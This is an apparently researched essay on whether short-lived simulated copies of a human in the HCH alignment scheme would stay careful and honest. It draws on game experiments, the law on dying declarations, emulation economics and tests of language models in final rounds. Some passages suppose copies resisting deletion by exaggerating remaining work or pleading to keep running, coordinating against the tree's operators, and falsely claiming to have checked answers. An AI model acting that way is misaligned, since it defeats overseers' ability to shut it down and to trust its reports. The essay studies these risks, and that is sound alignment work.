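They then compared each player's last day in the game with that player's earlier days. They counted an activity as unusually high if it was more than two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation) above the player's own average. This let them compare people who stayed until the deletion with people who had chosen to quit earlier. Neither group would face later penalties in the game, so if having no future were enough to cause violence, both should have become more violent.

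Only players who quit early became markedly more likely to kill other players. Among the activities most likely to increase on a player's last day, killing others ranked sixth for those who quit early and 48th for those who stayed. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who quit had lost interest in the game and, with it, their sense of responsibility. Those who stayed may have kept some loyalty to the game. Their victims were also about to lose everything anyway, while the victims of early quitters had to keep playing.

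Social contact increased among the players who stayed. On their last day they were especially likely to send and receive more mail, form more parties and exchange more items than usual. The mood of public chat, which the researchers scored by how pleasant its words were, did not worsen as the end approached, and it became clearly happier in the guild channel.

Players mostly stopped developing their characters. They completed fewer quests, gained fewer levels and changed their characters' abilities less often, whether they had stayed or quit early. Kang and colleagues conclude that players usually do these things for a later benefit and do not enjoy them much for their own sake. Players did make more items, apparently because they could not have kept what they lost in a failed attempt anyway.

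Players dropped work that would have benefited only their own future, but most did not turn on each other. The second result may matter as much as the first for a copied human, whose answer benefits somebody else. The evidence is limited because the players lost only a character and some weeks of effort. They could also meet again in a later version of the game, which gave some of them a practical reason to stay on good terms. The game had been through three earlier tests, so some players may already have experienced a deletion.

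### The last words of a dying person

Courts have long had to decide whether to believe people who are dying. In the English and American tradition, courts normally refuse hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because they rely on cross-examination to find out the truth and can't cross-examine someone who isn't there. Lau (2018) explains in *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence* that the American federal rules make exceptions for 28 types of statement, generally because the circumstances are thought to make them reliable. One exception covers dying declarations, such as a stabbed man's statement about who attacked him.

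Lau traces this exception to a medieval Latin maxim that the law does not presume a dying person to be lying. An English court gave the classic explanation in Rex v. Woodcock (1789). It reasoned that a person at the point of death has no hope left in this world, so "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and that the solemnity of the moment binds the person to tell the truth as strongly as an oath in court would.

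The first half of this explanation reveals a gap in the end-game argument. Someone without a future can't be rewarded later for honesty, but can't benefit later from a lie either. If neither choice brings any gain, even a weak preference for the truth is enough to make that person honest. Barack Obama made a similar remark about politics in 2014, when he said that he was "just telling the truth now" because he didn't have to run for office again. The die-roll experiments were different because participants could leave with more money by lying. The point also applies only to lying, not to carelessness, because a careful answer takes effort even from someone with no future.

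Judges have also pointed out that death does not remove every motive to lie. In 1868, the Illinois court in *Marshall v. Chicago & Great Eastern Railway Co* objected that a dying person may harbor "some vindictive feeling" toward whoever caused the injury. A dying man can want his enemy to hang even though he won't live to see it. The court also objected that a dying person may be in great pain, weak in body and mind, and unable to give a full and accurate account. These conditions can make even a sincere statement wrong. The court called the exception a dangerous innovation and opposed extending it to new kinds of cases.

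In 1877 a Wisconsin court raised further objections to dying declarations, quoted in the *Daily Journal*'s *Last Words on Dying Declarations*. The court said that dying people may want to shift responsibility for a wrong onto somebody else. They often speak in reply to leading questions, while the accused is absent and nobody can cross-examine them. The court concluded that these statements are "a dangerous kind of evidence".

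The second half of the Woodcock explanation may depend on religion. If dying people tell the truth because they expect God to judge them, they still expect a future in which they could be severely punished for lying. According to Stacks Law Firm's *Can a dying declaration be admitted in evidence*, some Australian judges followed this logic and refused to accept dying declarations from people who did not believe in God. In R v Golightly (1997), a Western Australian court held instead that people facing death have a motive "to die with truth", whatever their beliefs.

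None of this is evidence of how often dying people lie, and the long use of the exception does not show that the presumption is correct. The American jurist Richard Posner criticized the reasoning behind the exception in 2016, and the *Daily Journal* cites him in doubting that anything beyond "folk psychology" supports it. *§ 34.04 Dying Declarations*, a guide to the American federal rule, also justifies the exception on the separate ground of necessity, because the witness is no longer available. A court may therefore have a reason to hear a murdered person's last words even if dying people lie as often as anybody else.

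## Which reasons for care would a copied human lose, and which would remain?

A copy that knows it will end after one answer can't spend its pay later or benefit from a good reputation. It still has its conscience, its habits and its concern for other people. The four-step argument is therefore right that some reasons for care disappear, but how much less careful the copy becomes depends on how much those reasons contributed. The argument also works only if the machine contains a person who knows what is about to happen, and HCH may not contain one.

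### Whose answer does the machine give?

Step 3 of the argument, that the copy has no future after it answers and knows this, holds if HCH consists of simulated people who understand their situation. The Alignment Forum's entry on HCH supports this reading, since it describes humans who consult "simulations of themselves". On this reading, each copy is a digital person with Hugh's memories who reads a question, works on it, answers and ends.

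Under a prediction reading, the machine needs no such person. In the Arbital version of his text, Christiano wrote that the machine imitates "what the human would do if asked that question". A developer could approximate this by training a model to predict the answers the living Hugh gives with help from an earlier version of the machine. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that each further level of consultation needs another round of training, so a developer can approach the full HCH but never reach it.

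All the answers in that training come from Hugh, who has a salary, colleagues and a reputation to protect. If he checks his figures because his clients would remember a mistake, a good enough model learns to give the figures he would have reached after checking. It can do this without a future of its own, because it reproduces the results of Hugh's motives and doesn't need to share them. Step 3 then fails, because the model gives Hugh's answers and Hugh does have a future.

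Christiano's definition gives this reading some support, because it requires the machine to answer as Hugh would. If a simulated Hugh skimped on a question that the living Hugh would have answered carefully, the machine would not be imitating Hugh perfectly, so it would not be HCH. But the definition doesn't specify what Hugh believes about his situation while he answers, so a defender of the four-step argument can reply that a Hugh who knows he is a copy and slacks off is answering as Hugh would in that position.

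Whether a trained model would predict careful answers from Hugh depends on the training data and on the wording of the question. If Hugh received every training question on an ordinary working day, the model has learned to predict how he answers on such a day. If a new question began by telling the reader that he was a copy with one hour left, the model might predict Hugh's reaction to that news, which could include giving up.

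The prediction reading doesn't guarantee careful answers either. Hugh may have to supply thousands of them, and if he knows that nobody will read most of them, his reputation gives him little reason to check each one. The model would then learn carelessness from him, even though he still expects future interactions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which calls this kind of training imitative amplification, argues that the alignment of HCH is likely to depend heavily on which humans take part and what policy they follow, and that they might follow a bad one "accidentally (or purposefully)". An imperfect model can also fail for lack of skill, since Hugh's sentence "I have checked this" may be easier to reproduce than the checking.

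A simulated person might also not know that they are simulated. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by emulations of human brains, called ems. The ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality, so an em in an unusual situation suspects that it is in one. Hanson expects this suspicion to make the em especially loyal and reliable, presumably because someone may be testing it. A copy of Hugh that thought it might be the original would likewise keep some of his ordinary reasons for care. But a copy that knew how HCH works could estimate the odds, since at most one of the roughly 1.1 billion people in the ten-level tree described earlier is the living Hugh.

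### The last of many rounds, or the only one?

If the copy is a simulated person and knows it, its dealings with the researchers who hired Hugh resemble a repeated game in its last round. It remembers years of those dealings, and for the copy they end with this answer. But the question may come from another copy that began only an hour ago and that it will never hear from again, and that exchange resembles a one-shot game.

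If the copy's situation is a last round, its effort should fall below Hugh's usual level but still reflect how people treated him, so researchers who had treated Hugh fairly would get more careful copies. If it is a one-shot game, the copy's effort should depend only on how the asker puts the question and what the copy receives in return.

The two views predict about the same effort, if Gächter and Falk's workers are a guide. In the last period of a lasting relationship, their effort fell to about the level seen in one-shot interactions, and roughly half the workers in each setting were reciprocators. The difference between the views matters more to someone who wants careful copies and is deciding whether it is worth treating the original well.

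Unlike the students in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies also can't learn from earlier endings if developers start them all from the same saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, sees a related advantage in replacing emulations with fresh copies of one saved state, because none then lasts long enough for its values to change. Hugh could still find out how his copies behave, and any copies developers made from him after that would remember what he had learned.

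### What deletion removes and what it leaves

| Reason for care | What happens to it if the copy knows it will end |
|---|---|
| Own pay | Lost, except for what the copy can enjoy before it ends |
| Own reputation | Lost, unless the copy sees the original's future as its own |
| Return of favors | The hope of a later favor goes; the wish to repay an earlier one stays |
| Conscience | Mostly stays |
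| Habit | Stays, unless the habit itself depends on meeting people again |
| Concern for the asker | Stays |
| Concern for the original | Stays, and may grow |
| Concern for other copies | Appears for the first time |

Pay is the clearest example of a reason for care that a copy would lose. Unlike a worker who leaves a job, a copy can't spend its wages after its work ends, because it ends too. It can still be rewarded before then, but only in small ways. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a person who makes a one-day copy to help finish a report. If the copy works hard, it can have dinner that evening with its favorite people at its favorite restaurant.

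Deletion also reduces what a copy can gain by slacking. A copy that stops early gains a free afternoon, which may be worth little to it if it finds the question interesting.

A copy that has ended can't benefit from a good reputation, but the living Hugh can benefit or suffer if people know that the answer came from a copy of him. Whether this motivates the copy depends partly on whom it regards as itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity with a later person, roughly an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character, rather than strict identity. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer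 thought that the person dies.

A copy that accepts Parfit's view may see Hugh's tomorrow as its own tomorrow, with one day's memories missing. In Karnofsky's sketch, the original makes this case, promising the copy that it will go to sleep and keep living its life. When the copy questions this, the original replies, "Well, I do. And I'm you!" If the copy believes this, step 2 of the argument fails, because a reward that goes to Hugh goes to the same person. We can't tell from the survey how many people would believe it because, as Shulman notes, the teletransporter question is about a person's successor, while a copy in HCH is more like a sibling, since the original goes on living alongside it. The copy in the sketch is not convinced and says that this might still be dying.

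A copy has no reason to do favors in the hope that someone will return them after it is deleted. It can still repay kindness it remembers, as a reciprocator would, but reciprocators also repay bad treatment. Karnofsky's copy protests that it only wanted a copy to help with a report and never wanted to be the copy. A copy that resents its one-day life may work less, as temporary workers did when employers paid them less than promised. Deletion could therefore make even a reciprocator careless, although the four-step argument is only about people whose care is partly strategic.

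Conscience does not depend on a later reward, and the die-roll experiments suggest that it is a strong motive. A copy can still want to look honest to whoever reads its answer. Its wish not to remember having lied may weaken, because it has only a few hours left to remember the lie.

The copy starts with all of Hugh's habits. If he always rereads a page before handing it over, the copy will probably do the same. But if Hugh follows the rule of thumb Reuben and Suetens suggested, treating people well because he may meet them again, the copy may notice that the rule no longer applies. Habits are also less reliable in unfamiliar situations, such as waking up as a copy.

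The asker needs the answer whether or not the copy still exists, so deletion doesn't remove the copy's reason to care about the asker. Ought described the behavior it wanted from each worker similarly: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Distance could weaken this concern, though, because a copy proving one small result eight levels below the living Hugh may not know what the result is for or whether anyone will use it.

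A copy that cares about Hugh, the original, has a connection to the future that a dying person lacks. When someone dies, their family has to manage without them, but the copy's family still has Hugh, who can also finish what the copy cares about. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her "life projects and commitments". Concern for Hugh gives the copy a reason to take care whenever a good answer helps him, but it isn't always a reason to be honest. For example, a copy that had to judge whether the researchers should go on paying Hugh would have a motive to say yes.

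The last concern in the table is new, because Hugh had no copies before the process began. Copies in the middle of the tree rely on those below them, and sympathy might lead each to work harder for the others. It might also turn them against the people who run the tree. A copy that objects to deleting a billion others like itself could plead for them in its answer, or slant the answer so that they run for longer. Shulman argues that copies with identical, stable motives could coordinate without laws to enforce their agreements. This would help them pursue bad aims as well as good ones.

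### An economy of short-lived workers

Most writing on short-lived copies is about work and wages. Hanson calls these copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work in his imagined economy. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and retires or ends by the close of it, and many of its tasks take only an hour of subjective time. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although nobody benefits later from what they learn on the job. Hanson expects ems (emulated human minds) to see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as a death.

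Hanson gives spurs some jobs that depend on honesty, such as auditing and police work. A police spur could study private records and report only the crimes it found. He also describes a "safe" that helps two ems settle a disagreement when one of them can't reveal what it knows. Each em puts a spur into the safe, the spurs discuss the secret there, and only a single bit comes out, a yes or a no. The spurs are then deleted so they can't repeat the secret. But the answer is useful only if the spur is truthful at the end of its life, which the four-step argument puts in doubt. The safe avoids part of this problem because the spur that has to be convinced is a copy of the em that wants the answer, but a selfish spur would still gain nothing by judging the evidence carefully.

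Hanson expects ems to work well mainly because of selection and reputation. He calls all the copies of one human a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Their members would tend to be more conscientious and agreeable than people are today. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he described most ems as copies of the best few hundred humans. A clan's reputation would also outlast any single spur, and ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families.

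A critical review on the economics site Econlib (2016) argued that Hanson had not taken selection far enough. It suggested that if only a tiny, handpicked group of people become ems, most of them would be humble workaholics with little personal life, content to serve their employers. The objection was to Hanson's detailed picture of em society, but it also matters for HCH, because the developers could choose whom to copy. A person whose care was almost entirely non-strategic would lose almost none of it as a copy. Such a person is hard to identify, though, because an imitator behaves like a reciprocator until the last round. Shulman thought that developers could form a clear picture of an emulation's loyalties by testing copies of it thoroughly, staging situations for them and observing the software directly.

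Shulman also describes how an employer might save an emulation at its most productive moment, when it was rested and focused, and start a new copy from that state for each short task. Each copy would do the work and end immediately afterwards. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. But he thought that copies concerned only with themselves "would prefer to escape", so the employer would need what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

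Escape is a different problem from slacking, and it is missing from the four-step argument. The argument includes only the motives that deletion removes, but deletion also gives a copy that wants to live a new reason to resist. A copy that can only send back text can't run away, but it can try to persuade the reader to keep it running, for example by exaggerating how much work remains or hinting that it has found something important and needs more time.

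In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that copies don't need so much devotion. He argued that an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, and that ordinary property rights and contracts can achieve most of what Shulman wanted from shared values. He conceded that selection would somewhat favor ems who accept such terms peacefully. Contracts might well ensure that copies end on time, but they do less to ensure that a copy gives good answers. A contract can enforce only what somebody can check, and nobody can fine a copy that has already ended. The agreement may still influence a copy with a conscience, because the copy remembers making it.

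Hanson and Shulman had no copies to observe and based their expectations on economic reasoning about competition. Ought's proposals are closer to something people could try now. They use human workers who have 15 minutes for a short task and see only part of a larger problem. Afterwards, an employer can pay these workers, rate their work and hire them again. Trials with them could show whether people can solve a hard problem in small, separate pieces, but not how carefully people would work if they had no future.

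### How much care could disappear?

None of this determines the size of the loss, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

The first illustration concerns one person's effort, *e*. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 3 points to the person because of concern for others and 2 points because of reputation. Work becomes more tiring the more of it the person does, so total effort costs 5*e*²/2 points. The person's net gain is

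(3 + 2)*e* − 5*e*²/2.

A little more effort always brings 5 points per unit, while its cost per unit is 5*e* and keeps rising. The two are equal when *e* is 1, so the person stops there. In general,

effort = (concern + reputation) / cost.

The original has a reputation to protect and chooses an effort of (3 + 2)/5 = 1.0. The copy has lost the 2 points for reputation and chooses 3/5 = 0.6.

The copy makes 40 percent less effort because reputation accounted for 40 percent of the original's motivation. The percentage drop would be the same however hard the work was. It would be 100 percent for someone who worked only for reputation and zero for someone who had never cared about it.

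The other numbers may change too. If the copy's concern rose from 3 to 4 because it cared about the original, its effort would be 0.8. Effort might also be easier for the copy because it has no errands or other work waiting. If the difficulty fell from 5 to 3, effort would return to 1.0 even without reputation. But if resentment reduced the copy's concern from 3 to 1, effort would be only 0.2 at the original difficulty. Besides the first three steps, step 4 therefore requires that the copy's remaining reasons don't grow enough to make up for the lost ones, and that effort doesn't become much easier.

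The second illustration shows how a small loss of care can affect a large tree. Suppose a final answer depends on 100 subanswers, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent. If each copy makes an error 1 percent of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With a 2 percent error rate, the chance is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so one extra error per hundred answers cuts the chance of success by almost two-thirds. To succeed half the time, the copies could make no more than about one error in 145 answers.

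Some tasks tolerate errors better than others. A proof fails if one step is wrong, but an average of 100 estimates can survive several bad ones. Ought noted that, in its own proposals, the chance of a failure rises with the number of calls to a worker. A wrong answer from the middle of the tree can spoil the result if the workers who use it aren't careful. Workers can reduce their own responsibility by passing most of the task on, but they still have to divide it sensibly and make clear how far others can rely on their results. A copy that guesses can at least warn the next one by admitting it, instead of falsely claiming to have checked.

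### If one copy slacks, do the others slack too?

Copies that face the same decision will probably make the same choice. Vaniver, the commenter with the mathematical conjecture, described an extreme case in which Hugh passes a question on unchanged. Every copy then does the same, and the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work".

Even a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate if both players will make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. But if B is certain to choose the same as A, they earn 3 points each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so A does better by cooperating. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, and A's choice has no effect on B's. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice indicates about everything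 else, including what B will do.

Matching can matter a great deal to a copy that already cares about the final result. In the earlier example of 100 subanswers, if one copy lets its error rate rise from 1 to 2 percent while the others stay at 1 percent, the chance of complete success falls only from 36.6 to 36.2 percent. That copy might reasonably feel that its lapse hardly matters. If all 100 copies make the same choice, the chance falls to 13.3 percent. A copy that sees itself as choosing for all of them therefore has about 60 times as much at stake.

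If a copy doesn't care about the result, multiplying the stakes by 60 makes no difference to it. It might still have a selfish reason to be careful, because careful helpers would make its own day easier and its helpers choose as it does. But copies at the bottom of the tree have no helpers, so if they know their position, they can slack without making their own work harder. Copies one level up can predict this, so they can't expect careful helpers in return for their own care. The same reasoning then applies to each higher level up to the top, which is backward induction again, with levels in place of rounds.

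The reasoning is much weaker if no copy knows its level, so Richard Kennaway's question about the lowest copy matters in practice. Some versions of the scheme would reveal a copy's level. Vaniver suggested that copies pass along numbers showing how many times earlier copies had divided the question. In a simple version that Ought describes, workers take turns improving an answer, and each worker learns how many calls remain.

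Copies also won't match perfectly, because they receive different questions. One with a fascinating problem may work all day, while another with a tedious calculation gives up after an hour. The earlier assumption of independent errors becomes less accurate the more closely the copies match. If all 100 copies always made their mistakes together, a 1 percent error rate would give the tree a 99 percent chance of success. But when the tree did fail, every copy would have failed, and comparing their answers might not reveal the mistake.

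Cousin_it, the commenter who proposed the ten-level tree, also pointed out that the definition of HCH may have many solutions, or consistent ways for the whole tree to behave, some of them strange. Suppose Hugh works carefully when the subanswers he gets are careful and carelessly when they are not, much as conditional cooperators do. In an endless tree, the definition then allows both a tree of careful copies and a tree of careless ones. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique solution if the chain of questions never ends, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work. In a tree with a bottom level, the lowest copies receive no subanswers, so how carefully they work depends on their own motives, and the copies above them respond to what they produce.

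## Do language models behave differently when told that a round is the last?

A developer who wanted to approximate HCH today would use a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a large amount of human writing. Developers usually train the model further on example answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. The people it learns from have wages and careers to consider. If they put in less effort when they expect no further interaction, a model that only predicts their answers could learn to do the same, even though it has no wages or career.

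Researchers have so far looked for a last-round effect only in games. The models in these experiments were not trained to imitate a particular person, so they are only a rough stand-in for a copy of Hugh.

### Three patterns in round 10

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. One was the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Every prompt stated the total number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two choices, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence the model. The end-game analysis covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from the prisoner's dilemma and other games of cooperation.

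Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56.9 percent of last rounds, far more often than people usually do. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and stayed above 54 percent through round 9, but it never cooperated in round 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round, so its rate had little room to fall at the end.

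Gemini 3 Pro behaved like an imitator, and its written reasoning also changed in round 10. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". The Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in the last round.

A smaller experiment also found an end-game effect in a Gemini model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini Pro agents acted as firms choosing how much to produce. The firms earn most together if each produces 3.75 units, but two selfish firms would settle on 5 each. The agents learned to produce 3.75, but in round 9 one of them raised its output to 4.5. In the last round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. The paper illustrates this with individual games, so we know the pattern can occur but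 not how often.

### Why Claude may have kept cooperating

Affonso cautions that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction when they decide whether to cooperate, so Claude Opus 4.6 may not be a reciprocator. Round 10 requires very little backward induction, though, so the main doubt is whether the model compared the payoffs at all. It was probably able to, because the 25 models differed much less in strategic skill than in cooperation. But the sample prompt in the paper doesn't include an instruction to earn as many points as possible, and Affonso did not test different goals at scale.

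The fall from nearly 100 percent to 57 percent may not be an end-game effect either. The most capable models played only against fixed strategies, some of which defect often or always. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after one had defected. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round 9, those same rates would produce 56.9 percent cooperation in round 10, even if it treated the last round like any other.

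This can't explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro. Over all rounds, it cooperated 77.5 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated, and some of its opponents always cooperated. Yet in round 10 it defected against all of them.

The samples were small for the most capable models, which played each fixed strategy once per game. Some models played as few as 56 games of cooperation, so a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. The rate of zero is more certain, because a model that cooperated in 10 percent of last rounds would have less than a 1 in 300 chance of never doing so in 56 games.

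Cooperation also changed greatly between versions from the same developer. Across all rounds, it fell from 50.3 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A model's behavior in round 10 therefore seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, not just on the human writing it learned from.

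### Smaller models that ignored the last round

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game with the same rules as the earlier example: four players with 20 tokens each. People's contributions had fallen by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

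After training to follow instructions, the largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an 80 percent chance of another round than when it described a ten-round game. The smaller models gave about the same either way. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round", even the largest model gave its usual amount at all but one of the settings for how random its choices are. He concludes that the model adopts a level of generosity that suits the general type of game, without working out what its position in the game implies.

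The prompt may partly explain the result. The printed version describes a ten-round task, lists two completed rounds and then announces the final round. If the experiment used this exact wording, the model received contradictory information. The neutral version also contained no instruction to earn as much as possible.

When Teo told the same model how much the others would give, it adjusted its own contribution about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do. A model standing in for human subjects can therefore match people closely on one measure of cooperation and still fail to reproduce how they behave at the end of the game. Teo suggests that larger models may be capable of the backward induction that his lacked, which would fit the Gemini results.

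### The same record with a different ending

A cleaner test would change only what the model knows about the future. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *COOPSHIFT*, using seven families of small, publicly available models. In each family, they compared a base model that had only learned to continue text, a version trained on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards.

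Each model saw the same scripted records of earlier play and chose a move in round 41. One prompt stated that the game would end after this round, and the other gave a 99 percent chance of another round. The first two columns of figures below show the cooperation rate in percent, averaged over the three stages. The last three show how many percentage points higher cooperation was when another round was likely, so an end-game effect appears as a positive number.

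| Game | Cooperative choice | Final round | Another likely | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Shared resource | Take little | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Donation | Pay to help others | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer | Pay for what everyone needs | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
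| Assurance | Join a risky group project | 72.9 | 75.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Trust | Invest, or repay an investor | 73.9 | 75.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 53.2 | 40.7 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. The figures for this game are average claims on a scale from 0 to 100.

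Only the shared-resource game showed a clear end-game effect, which grew with each stage of training. In the traveler's dilemma, the models undercut each other more when another round was likely, the opposite of what end-game reasoning predicts. In the other five games, the average difference was 3 points or less, smaller than the typical variation between model families.

The models may have held back in the shared-resource game because people usually save a resource for later, although each round's payoffs in this game depend only on what the players take in that round. Also, only the prompt with a likely next round said that the player's move would be visible in later rounds and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run. Either statement could have caused some of the difference.

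Liu and colleagues also found that a record of past play affects models' choices in a final round. In another public goods test, models trained on examples contributed about 36 percent of the time in a final round when the prompt included records from real games between models, and about 52 percent of the time when it didn't. After the later training, the figures were about 35 and 47 percent. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing in a final round, whatever the record showed. But the size of the difference varied widely between families, and hiding the record also made the prompt much shorter. If a stand-in for Hugh behaved like this, its last answer could still depend on how other people had treated it.

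### When another round is unlikely

A model may also know only that the game will probably end soon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last. They stated that chance in the prompts and told the models to earn as many points as possible.

The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the formula from the start shows when cooperation is worthwhile. The middle columns give the expected points against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated.

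| Chance that a round is the last | Keep cooperating | Defect at once | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the one tournament where cooperating was no longer worthwhile, even with a friendly partner. Its written explanations sometimes gave the chance that the game would end as a reason to take points now. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in that tournament than in any other, though not necessarily because it became more generous. Most games there lasted a single round, so its cooperation rate mainly reflects opening moves, made before an opponent has given any reason to retaliate.

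The two models also faced different opponents. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that earned more in one phase received more copies in the next. In the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini later played mostly against copies of itself. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so another run could have given somewhat different rates.

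### Models that didn't know when the game would end

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected a mistake in their earlier interpretation. Seven models had played 15-round games of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange promises. The paper's first version, from March 2026, compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction that both players defect throughout.

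However, the prompts gave the number of the current round but not the total, so a model in round 15 had no reason to think the game was about to end. The corrected version reports that cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15. This cooperation was therefore not a departure from backward induction, and it can't show how the models would behave in a round they knew was the last.

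The correction also removed a decline that could have been mistaken for an end-game effect. A limit on the length of answers had caused some models to return blanks, which the software recorded as defections. This happened in 78 percent of Kimi K2's moves. With the blanks included, cooperation seemed to fall to 76 percent as the game went on, but it stayed close to 90 percent in the real answers.

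Other recent experiments also hide which round is last. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model plays 30 rounds but is told only that there is a good chance of another round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses games of 100 rounds, but its printed prompt describes them only as "many rounds".

### From a move in a game to the quality of an answer

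Even a clear end-game effect in these games would not show that a model answers questions carelessly. Cooperating and defecting take the same work, since the model only has to name one option, whereas a careful answer to a hard question takes more steps than a careless one. Workers in the gift-exchange game chose how much costly effort to put in, but the experiments with language models don't measure any such choice.

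Defecting can even be the more careful response. If the instructions are to score as many points as possible, the correct move in round 10 is to defect, and a model that overlooks the round number may cooperate by mistake. Human participants took their earnings home, but a model keeps nothing, so it may treat the game as an exercise to solve. Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round and Claude cooperated, but it doesn't follow that Gemini would cut corners on a final question or that Claude would check its work.

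Researchers could test for end-game effects directly by asking a model questions with known answers and telling it, in half of the cases, that it will be deleted after answering. They could then compare the two groups on how many answers were right and how often the model falsely claimed to have checked something. As of autumn 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest example is a prompt in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) that tells a model to say goodbye because "this is the last thing you'll ever say". A second model grades the reply only on how strongly it resists being shut down. This grade is relevant to the worry that a copy might plead to keep running, but it doesn't measure whether the reply is accurate or honest.

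There appear to be no published tests with a known last round on models released since the middle of 2026. Affonso's April 2026 study tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models with such results. Cooperation changed so much between earlier versions that these results are a poor guide to how the models' successors will behave.

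## What could keep a copy careful and honest without a future of its own?

Companies, political parties and pension schemes depend on people who will soon leave, and economists have studied several ways to keep such people cooperating. Most of these remedies give the person something to gain or lose after the last task. A copy that ends as soon as it answers cannot gain or lose anything afterwards. A remedy can still influence the copy if it takes effect before the copy ends or affects someone the copy cares about. Otherwise, developers would have to copy people who are careful without any reward.

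### A lasting group with short-lived members

Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that people cooperate more when they belong to a group that will outlast them than they would in a single game. Newer members can reward or punish older ones, and they expect later arrivals to treat them the same way.

In a pension scheme, for example, each generation pays for the one before it and depends on the one after it. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) tested a simple version with 77 students in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*. The players form a line, and each makes one choice, which is whether to support the player before them. They then wait for the next player's choice. Their earnings in guilders are:

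| | Next player supports you | Next player does not |
|---|---|---|
| You support the previous player | 50 | 15 |
| You do not | 70 | 30 |

If the next player's choice is fixed, refusing earns 15 or 20 guilders more than supporting. But if everyone supports the previous player only when all earlier players gave support, a selfish player does better by giving support, even though the previous player can never return the favor. Giving support then earns 50 guilders, while refusing earns 30 because the next player refuses in turn.

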